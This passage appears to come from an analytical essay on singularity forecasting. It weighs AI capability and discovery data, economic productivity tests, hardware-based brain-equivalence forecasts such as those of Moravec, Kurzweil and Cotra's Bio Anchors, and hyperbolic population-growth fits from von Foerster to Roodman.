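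Loss also measures only part of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. That stage can have a large effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

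The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend but broader measures of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a research note of 5 December, hypothesised that models differ in how well they use longer answers. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the sevenfold figure cannot be taken as a sevenfold speed-up.

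### Bugs, algorithms and theorems

People outside the AI companies can look for faster progress by counting discoveries. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR looked for changes of pace since January and found the clearest one in computer security. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August, compared with six in all of 2025, and AI had found at least 18 of the 39. But the more serious categories of flaw generally grew more slowly, and the number of flaws that attackers were known to exploit grew by only 10 percent in half a year, while total disclosures grew by 45 percent. People were also spending heavily on looking for flaws. The rising count therefore partly reflects more effort and more minor findings.

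METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of how efficient algorithms are. Software improvements had added about 50 rating points a year to the chess program Stockfish since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. Another measure was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. Between 2010 and 2024, mathematicians lowered the best known exponent by only 0.0024, to 2.371339.

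This part of the survey was out of date within three months. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which means it cannot be lowered further, as Andreas Maier described that month. The drop of 0.121 is about fifty times the total reduction from 2010 to 2024.

Mathematics is the best place to look for a speed-up in thinking alone. It needs no laboratories or factories, and a computer can check a finished proof, so D in the formula is close to zero. But discoveries are hard to count fairly. One of METR's lists was the 18 problems that the mathematician Steve Smale published in 1998 as a challenge for the next century. By August 2026, METR counted five as resolved. One of the five was resolved with AI's help, by a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial equations can be reversed.

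At least two more have followed, both in November. One was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is the first problem on Smale's list. The other was an AI solution to the ninth, released by OpenAI. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the ninth one of the two big open problems in her field. The problem is to find a method of linear programming (choosing the best plan under a set of limits) whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the data have.

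Before 2026, people resolved four of Smale's problems in about 27 years. AI then helped to resolve at least three in one year, roughly 20 times the old rate. If solutions still arrived at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more in a given year would be about one in two thousand. This is strong evidence that something changed, but the factor of 20 isn't a measurement of s, because AI companies choose famous problems and use large amounts of computing power on them, and there is no record of how many other problems they tried without success.

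AI also builds on earlier human work. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In a November report by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside committee accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. Such a proof may replace the last few years of a long effort, in which case W had already shrunk before the AI began.

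Ordinary research had changed much less by the middle of the year. Brand (2026) analysed papers and abstracts from a large online archive in *Where is the acceleration of science?*. The number of papers had risen fastest in AI, but papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. Output per author had grown mainly because each paper listed more authors. The data end in June, before the main mathematical results, and cover the number of results but not their importance. Still, if science were accelerating broadly on the scale that singularity forecasts require, the data should show some sign of it.

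### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked what an approaching singularity would look like in national statistics. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, makes the answer depend on how easily cheap computing can replace everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose output Y comes from information I and all other inputs X:

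Y = [aI^ρ + (1 − a)X^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here a is the weight of information. This is a simplified version of Nordhaus's reasoning, and the value a = 0.1 is only an example. If I and X both start at 1, and information then becomes a thousand times more abundant while everything else stays the same, the results are:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output, as a multiple of its old level | Information's share of income |
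|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 53% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 78% |

At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = I^a × X^(1 − a). When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling however cheap computing becomes, because the other inputs limit it. In this example, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is about 11 percent above the old level. When σ is above 1, growth in information alone can raise output without limit, and information's share of income keeps rising.

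Nordhaus could therefore look for signs of a singularity years in advance. If consumers were driving the economy towards one, they would spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest. If producers were driving it, capital would take a growing share of national income, information technology would make up a growing share of that capital, and growth in productivity and wages would speed up.

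Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Spending had not shifted towards the goods that were becoming cheaper, and productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software within capital had both risen, as the theory predicts, but at that pace they would take about a century to reach the levels of a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate large language models, so his tests could not have detected an effect of today's AI.

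Recent American figures are similarly mixed. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so this measure still shows no acceleration. Capital's share of income looks more suggestive. The *International Business Times* reported in December that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the rest of that income includes taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as profits, and a record low does not show whether AI caused it.

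Total output grew much faster than productivity in that quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. Axios attributed the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by the construction of AI facilities. A new data centre counts as output even if its AI never makes anyone more productive, so this growth is evidence of confidence in AI more than of its effects. Companies report modest results. In a McKinsey survey published in August, 37 percent said AI had affected their operating profit at all, the same share as in the previous survey.

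### Why faster AI research barely shows in productivity

AI research can double its pace with little effect on national productivity figures because it is a tiny part of the economy. An improvement raises national productivity by roughly its size multiplied by the share of the economy in which it occurs. If AI research made up 0.3 percent of the economy and its output per hour doubled, national productivity would see a one-time rise of about 0.3 percent. New theorems add even less to the figures because they are not sold.

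Larger gains have to come from other people using the technology. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up a tenth of the country's working hours. Once every business has adopted it, output per hour will be about 5 percent higher. If adoption takes ten years, this adds half a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour, which is valuable but hard to distinguish from normal variation. In December, *Fortune* reported Census Bureau figures showing that only a quarter of American businesses use AI.

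One reading of the record is that the large effect is still to come. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings laid out around a central steam engine. AI has had far less time. Anthropic's acceleration began only in late 2025, and OpenAI's results on matrix multiplication and linear programming came out after the third quarter. On this reading, a singularity forecast has to add years of adoption to D, but s could still be large.

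On the other reading, the effect will stay limited because σ is below 1 in most of the economy. A hospital with unlimited free analysis still needs nurses and beds. As AI makes analysis cheaper, the hospital spends a smaller part of its budget on it, so each further improvement matters less. The slow productivity growth of the internet era and Nordhaus's finding about consumer spending both fit this account. Here the limit applies to s itself, and waiting longer does not remove it. But σ could rise if robots learned to do the nurses' work, and that rise could not be predicted from past data.

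National averages can't yet show which of the two readings is right, because both imply productivity growth near 2 percent in 2026. Data from individual industries may show it sooner. More than 60 percent of firms in computing and publishing already use AI, so if the effect is only delayed, productivity there should start growing faster than in the rest of the economy within a few years.

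## Dates from trends in computing power

One way to calculate an arrival date is to ask when an affordable computer will match the brain. The forecaster estimates how many operations a brain performs each second, finds out how many a fixed sum of money buys today, and extends the price trend until the two figures meet. If B is the brain's speed, C the speed that the money buys in the starting year, and T the doubling time, then

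crossing year = starting year + T × log₂(B/C)

The number of doublings a computer still needs to match a brain is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the brain's speed to the computer's. If a brain is a million times faster than a $1,000 computer, the computer would match it after about 20 doublings, or about 20 years at one doubling a year.

### Two estimates of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, revised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain several times. In 1974 he put it at a trillion operations a second, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Researchers' computers then managed about a million, and his colleagues thought the estimate far too pessimistic. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) argued that engineers could close this gap in ten years. In his 1988 book *Mind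 Children*, he raised the estimate to 10 trillion and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also credits him with a 1988 forecast of AGI in 2010, which proved wrong.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) bases its estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain on the retina, because robot vision programs already did some of the same work. By its count, a retina makes about a million detections of edges and movements, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

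The weak step is the one from retina to brain. Moravec puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume gives only 1 trillion. He preferred volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The size difference is a reason to go above 1 trillion, but it doesn't show that a larger neuron does proportionately more computing.

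Moravec checked his figure for the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of an ordinary computer running 3 trillion instructions a second. This was a thirtieth of his figure, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

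In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing capacity from the connections between its neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. He called this figure conservatively high and noted that other estimates were lower by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

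Kurzweil allowed 200,000 calculations a second for each neuron, 200 times the 1,000 instructions Moravec allowed, largely because they counted different things. Moravec thought 1,000 was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but enough per neuron for an efficient program that reproduces what a thousand neurons do together.

### From an estimate to a year

In 1997, according to Kurzweil, $2,000 of specialised chips could perform 2 billion neural connection calculations a second. Reaching his estimate of the brain's capacity, 20 million billion a second, takes 23.3 doublings, which at one a year gives 2020. An ordinary personal computer, starting from about 150 million instructions a second for $1,000 in 1998, needs 27 doublings and reaches that capacity in 2025. Kurzweil preferred the earlier date because he expected most computing to consist of neural connection calculations by then.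 The book's chapter summary predicts brain capacity for $1,000 in 2019, but the chapter itself puts the price at $4,000 in 1999 dollars.

Moravec's figure of 100 trillion is only 19.3 doublings from the same 1998 computer. Computers of the same price would reach it in 2017 if computing per dollar doubled every year, or in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months. Moravec expected home computers to have this much power before 2030.

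Because the formula contains a logarithm, even a large error in the brain estimate moves the date only moderately:

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay if T = 1 year | Delay if T = 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 16.6 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 25 years |

Kurzweil relied on this when the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. In a panel discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil answered that a thousandfold error would delay his predicted date by nine years and a billionfold error would delay it by 26. If computing power doubled steadily every year, the delays would be 10 and 30 years, so he was also assuming that the doublings would keep getting faster.

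The answer is correct about B, but it assumes that T is correct. If T is 2.5 years instead of one, Kurzweil's 23.3 doublings take 58 years and the crossing moves from 2020 to 2055. With T at one year, B would have to be wrong by a factor of about 30 billion to cause the same delay. Both men chose a fast trend. Moravec reported that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s, and he saw hints that the pace would increase further.

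Dettmers (2015) estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its signalling step by step with an artificial neural network. The estimate was so high that Dettmers argued a singularity this century is unlikely.

### What the money bought

Computers in 2019 fell far short of Kurzweil's figure. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares his prediction with Apple's iMac Pro, a version of which cost over $10,000 and could perform 11 trillion operations a second. The $4,000 price in Kurzweil's prediction was equivalent to about $6,000 after inflation. Even ignoring the difference in price, the iMac Pro was about 1,800 times too slow, a gap of nearly 11 doublings.

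An iMac is a poor test, however, because Kurzweil had in mind hardware specialised for neural calculations. Graphics cards, which companies now use to run neural networks, come closer. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, which is roughly $1,000 in 1999 dollars. Its speed depends on numerical precision, meaning how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. A 32-bit number can take about four billion different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so a chip can do many more 4-bit operations in the same time. Nvidia's specifications give these speeds:

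| Precision | Trillions of operations a second | Share of Kurzweil's figure | Multiple of Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 105 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 4-bit | 1,676 | 8% | 17 |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3,352 | 17% | 34 |

The last row applies only to networks in which half the numbers are zeros arranged in a suitable pattern. Even with that row included, the card does not reach 20 million billion at any precision. It reaches Moravec's 100 trillion about five years before his deadline, but the buyer also needs a computer to run it.

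A precise judgment would require knowing which of these operations corresponds to one step in a brain. Moravec assumed that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, stores about one byte, or eight bits, which suggests that 32-bit arithmetic is more precise than necessary. But calculating a single connection takes a multiplication and an addition, which chip makers usually count as two operations, so the speeds in the table should perhaps be halved. The table also shows peak speeds, and real programs run slower.

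Changing the estimate of the brain's computing power can also turn a missed forecast into a successful one. Kurzweil later wrote that he had derived about 100 trillion calculations a second for *The Singularity Is Near*, but used a range up to 100 times higher to be conservative. The 2025 card matches a brain at the bottom of that range. In a later timeline in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, he used the top of the range and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in 2020. The 2025 card still falls short of that figure.

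Kurzweil's trend failed under either estimate of the brain's computing power. He started from a billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 1997, and doubling that every year reaches Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion by 2014. At 32-bit precision, $1,000 didn't buy that much computing power until about 2025, which implies a doubling time of 20 months. The 4-bit figure, which includes operations skipped because they involve zeros, implies 15 or 16 months. If those rates continue, $1,000 in 1999 dollars will buy the higher estimate, 20 million billion operations a second, in about 2038 at the 32-bit rate or 2028 at the 4-bit rate.

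Memory is further behind Kurzweil's forecast than speed is. He expected that by 2023, $1,000 would buy a million billion bits, his estimate of the brain's memory. The RTX 5090 holds 32 gigabytes, nearly 4,000 times less. He noted that programmers can trade speed for memory, but the card is also below his speed estimate, so it has no speed to spare.

### Whether software follows hardware

The crossing year is when a computer becomes fast enough. To turn it into an arrival date, a forecaster has to assume that somebody will write the right software by then or soon afterwards.

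Moravec supported this assumption with a historical argument. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but shrinking budgets kept most AI researchers on machines that ran about a million instructions a second, which Moravec blamed for the field's slow progress. After 1990 the computing power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, humorously put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

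The economist Robin Hanson and Moravec discussed whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer (Hanson and Moravec 1998). If it did, Hanson suggested, the field should give supercomputers to a few researchers and dismiss the rest.

Supercomputers provide a test of the assumption, because they reached the brain estimates long before home computers did. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and Moravec noted that they exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, his 1988 figure for the brain. China's Tianhe-2 passed Kurzweil's much higher figure in 2013. No machine with human-level intelligence followed in either case. Moravec had offered an explanation in 1998, when he argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available.

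That explanation leaves out Moravec's prediction, in the same paper, that large computers at a factory would train programs, which the manufacturer would then copy into many cheaper robots. AI companies work in much the same way today. Because a trained program can be copied, one expensive training run can serve millions of users, so a company can afford to spend far more than $1,000. A budget a thousand times larger brings the crossing ten doublings closer.

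Kurzweil expected the software to come from copying the brain's design. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he described a "grand project" to reverse engineer the brain and compared it to sequencing the human genome. The software came from training on data instead. Having enough hardware did help, but mainly because training uses so much of it, and the formula has no term for training. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. At Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations a second, a human brain would need about 30 years to perform that many. That is roughly how long a person takes to grow up and become an expert, but GPT-3 was nowhere near an expert.

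The dates have held up better than the hardware forecasts. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used similar estimates to argue for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* adds that in about 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s, and it calls the method's record "surprisingly good" compared with what most people expected then. The praise is fair as a comparison of forecasters, but it judges old forecasts by newer ones. Two errors also partly cancelled out, since computing per dollar grew more slowly than Kurzweil expected while AI companies spent vastly more money.

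### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, usually called "Bio Anchors", added the missing estimate of the computation needed for training. It forecast "transformative AI", AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 explainer by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra first estimated how much computation a brain performs, then how much it would take to train a neural network of that capacity with 2020 methods, and then how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount. Finally, she projected the price of computing and developers' willingness to pay for it, to estimate when someone could afford the training run.

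The training requirement was very uncertain, so Cotra averaged several guesses, the "anchors" in the report's name. One was the computation that all animals' nervous systems had performed over evolution. Others started from the human brain and varied with the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. This gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten.

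In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing, before the present boom in data centres began, that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, and with coming close on both spending and the price of computing. Yet most forecasters now give dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s.

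### The input that failed

The largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year. Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's data, puts the actual rate at 200 percent, which means that the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, 2012's leading network. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra then lowered this rate of improvement, because researchers had been working directly on that narrow benchmark and nobody could do the same for a transformative system that did not yet exist. Cotra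 should have raised the rate instead, though the reasoning was sensible. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the large savings on the easy task of matching AlexNet, while the most advanced systems still had much more room for improvement.

A simplified calculation shows how much this one input matters. Cotra's requirement was roughly 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training run, that is, 10^12 times as much. "Effective compute" is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If it grows at a constant rate from 2020, the gap closes in these years:

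| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, algorithms improving 30% a year | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Algorithms at the measured AlexNet rate, 68% | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Algorithms at 200% | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| All inputs updated | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

The first date is earlier than Cotra's median partly because she expected growth in spending to slow later. Correcting only the estimated rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by about nine years, and updating everything else brings it forward by one more. Using the unadjusted AlexNet rate would have removed about four of those nine years of error, so the rest of the error was already in the best data available to her.

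More elaborate versions of the model also give earlier dates. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) updated Davidson's model with measured growth rates and got full automation of the economy around 2030. It puts the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original. These figures differ from Alexander's 10.7 and 3.6, but both comparisons show much faster growth than the modellers had assumed.

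Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. As nostalgebraist pointed out early on, her forecast for it was based on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. His criticism explains why the model gave so little probability to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely. The anchors that attracted the most ridicule hardly affected the result. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor based on a human brain that plans over hours to days would barely change the estimate.

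Researchers still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the computation needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold in a year. A commenter replied that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Matching an inefficient model is easier than improving on an efficient one, so the rate of catching up should be estimated separately from the rate of progress in the most advanced systems. If the 60-fold rate applied to those systems, Cotra's gap would have closed in 2025, without any transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

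A deeper disagreement is over how much computation it takes to train AGI. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that estimating this was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. Growth rates can be measured now, but the training requirement will stay unknown until AGI exists. At 10.7-fold growth a year, AGI in 2032 would mean that Cotra's estimate was about right, and AGI in 2027 would mean that it was about 60,000 times too high.

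## Dates from curves fitted to history

Forecasters can estimate a singularity date from historical growth without knowing how much computation AGI requires. They fit an equation to the size of the human population or economy over thousands of years and calculate when the equation reaches infinity. The American historian Henry Adams tried a version of this in 1909. As Fisher and Severini recount, he started from the rate at which coal production doubled, extended the pattern to human thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

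### The doomsday equation

The most famous of these dates, 13 November 2026, has passed. In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Mora and Amiot, calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

The paper starts from a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills up. People can communicate and work together against nature, so the authors supposed that a larger human population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

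N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever half the remaining time passes. An exponent near 1 corresponds to an r of about 2 in the feedback equation dA/dt = cA^r, which is why the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

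The stated error in the date was 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Von Foerster and his co-authors also ran the equation backwards, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

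The table compares the equation's value in the middle of each year with the World Bank estimates in FRED's *Population, Total for World*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis:

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 11% too low |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | almost none |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
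| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 16 times too high |

The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the predictions looked remarkably accurate until about 1993. The population totals support this, but they matched the curve almost perfectly in 1993 because the real population, which had been above the curve, was crossing below it. Its growth rate had already fallen below the curve's in about 1975, and by 1993 it was 1.6 percent a year, while the equation required 3 percent. Anyone who checked only the totals would have seen the closest match about 18 years after growth began to fall behind.

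The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the paper's successes and eventual failure in *Science* in 2026, under the title *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), which links to Birchenall's essay, reports that the curve stopped fitting closely in the late 1970s. It also reports that the relationship between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s, only a few years after the paper appeared.

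The forecast fails even allowing for its stated error of 5.5 years. If the date when the population becomes infinite moves to the end of that range, in 2032, and the other numbers stay the same, the equation gives 31 billion people in mid-2026. The United Nations projection for that date is 8.3 billion, according to Visic, in *Population When You Were Born*. The stated error covered only scatter in the data, on the assumption that the population would stay on the curve.

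Von Foerster and his colleagues gave two reasons for trusting the extrapolation. The first was that earlier forecasters could have made it too, with an error that shrank over time. They said Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of the right date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. But this shows only that successive fits agreed with the 1960 fit. The second reason was that the date lay only 4 percent beyond the last data point, measured in years. But under their equation, the population had doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it had to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

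### Whether the authors believed it

When the paper came out, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described von Foerster as predicting extinction with "earnest and scholarly equations". Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who later discussed the paper with von Foerster, disagrees. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026), he criticises Birchenall for overlooking the paper's tongue-in-cheek tone. Rocha says von Foerster wanted to show that a self-regulating system can't be predicted from past data, and to urge people to act before a resource shortage forced them to.

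Rocha is relying partly on memory, but the paper supports this reading. Its subtitle includes the condition "if it grows as it has grown", and its last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. By the paper's calculation, this meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Cohen told *Newsweek* that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children, which is true of the equation but not of the paper as a whole. UN figures given by Visic show fertility falling from 5.31 children per woman in 1963 to 2.23 in 2026, close to what the paper recommended.

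One prediction in the paper does seem to have been serious. The paper concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep the growing population fed for at least three more generations. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) counts this as correct so far, because human ingenuity has kept the world mostly fed.

Headlines can easily omit the condition attached to a curve like this one. The physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko recently revisited the doomsday scenario with a new model, which Gizmodo covered under the headline *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests*. Zaccone stressed that the result illustrated how populations might respond to sudden changes and was "not a forecast".

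### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper had little to say about how cooperation makes a population grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer filled this gap. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, begins with the observation that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. So

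growth rate of technology = gp

where p is the population and g is each person's inventiveness. The second step comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology did not make people richer for long, because they had more surviving children until income per person fell back to its old level. Population therefore grew along with technology:

growth rate of population = gp/(1 − α)

Here α is the weight of labour in production. If α is two thirds, population grows three times as fast as technology. Whatever the value of α, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, as in von Foerster's equation.

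Kremer's data go back a million years and broadly follow this pattern. Population grew by about 0.06 percent a year in the two centuries after AD 1, by about 0.6 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century and by 2 percent in the 1960s. He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa. Over the following millennia, the regions that started with more people advanced faster. This is better evidence than a fitted curve because it compares separate societies, although only a handful.

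The loop can still drive growth to infinity in a finite time even if research becomes harder. Kremer considered a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a smaller and smaller percentage increase as technology improves. With α at two thirds, the growth rate then rises with p^(2/3) instead of p, so growth is slower.

The loop breaks down if people have fewer children as they grow richer. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of the model. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so when technology improves quickly enough, incomes rise. If people at high incomes have smaller families, population growth eventually falls, even though inventions keep coming. The slowdown shows in the doubling times that the mathematician Sarah Hart gives in *News just in* (Hart, 2026). The population took 48 years to go from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to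 go from 4 to 8 billion. On von Foerster's curve, the second doubling should have taken about half as long as the first.

Recent figures weaken Kremer's correlation. TechSpot reports that adding UN data up to 2023 has a large effect because the newest data points also have the largest populations.

The oldest figures pose a different problem, because nobody counted the people. For AD 1, von Foerster's curve gives about 95 million and Kremer's table gives 170 million. TechSpot notes that estimates of early populations depend partly on assumptions about technology and land use. If a historian assumes that better farming supported more people, the resulting estimates will show population rising with technology whether or not it did.

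### Later fits and later dates

In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette published *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*. They fitted curves to two thousand years of population and economic output, and to long records of stock prices. The curves for population and output both gave a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Johansen and Sornette interpreted this date as an abrupt change to a different kind of growth, and did not expect anything to become infinite. They saw the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the change had already begun.

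This interpretation avoids the absurdity of an infinite population, but it also makes the forecast hard to refute. If population growth can peak 80 years before the singularity without counting against the forecast, a slowdown fits the theory as well as an acceleration does. The stated error ranges of the 1960 and 2001 forecasts also don't overlap, since the first runs from 2021 to 2032 and the second from 2042 to 2062.

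Robin Hanson fitted much the same history with curves that don't reach infinity at any finite date. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) used estimates of world output covering two million years and divided them into three periods of steady exponential growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. It grew a few hundredfold in each of the first two periods before a faster one began. At its present rate, it would grow that much in about 125 years.

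Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" another transition within a century, to an economy that doubles in days. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by the two past ratios, about 280 and 60, gives a new doubling time between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own figure is shorter because his fitted industrial economy eventually doubles faster than every 15 years. The evidence is weak because three periods contain only two transitions, which are very little basis for predicting when a third will come or how large it will be.

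The most careful of these models is in economist David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. It is fitted to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The earlier fits assume that history follows a fixed curve with the data scattered around it, but in Roodman's model chance affects growth itself, so a plague or a burst of invention changes the starting point for everything that follows. The model therefore produces many possible futures instead of one, and in half of them output reaches infinity by about 2047.

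Roodman checked how well the model would have predicted each period from the data before it. Compared with its predictions, growth was surprisingly fast during the industrial revolution and surprisingly slow in recent decades. One reason may be that the model treats luck in each period as independent of luck in the period before. It therefore treats a lasting change, such as the fall in birth rates, as a run of bad luck that could end at any time, which makes the date too early. Roodman did not take infinite output literally either. He thought the result showed that economic growth is less stable than it looks and could end in a collapse as well as an explosion.

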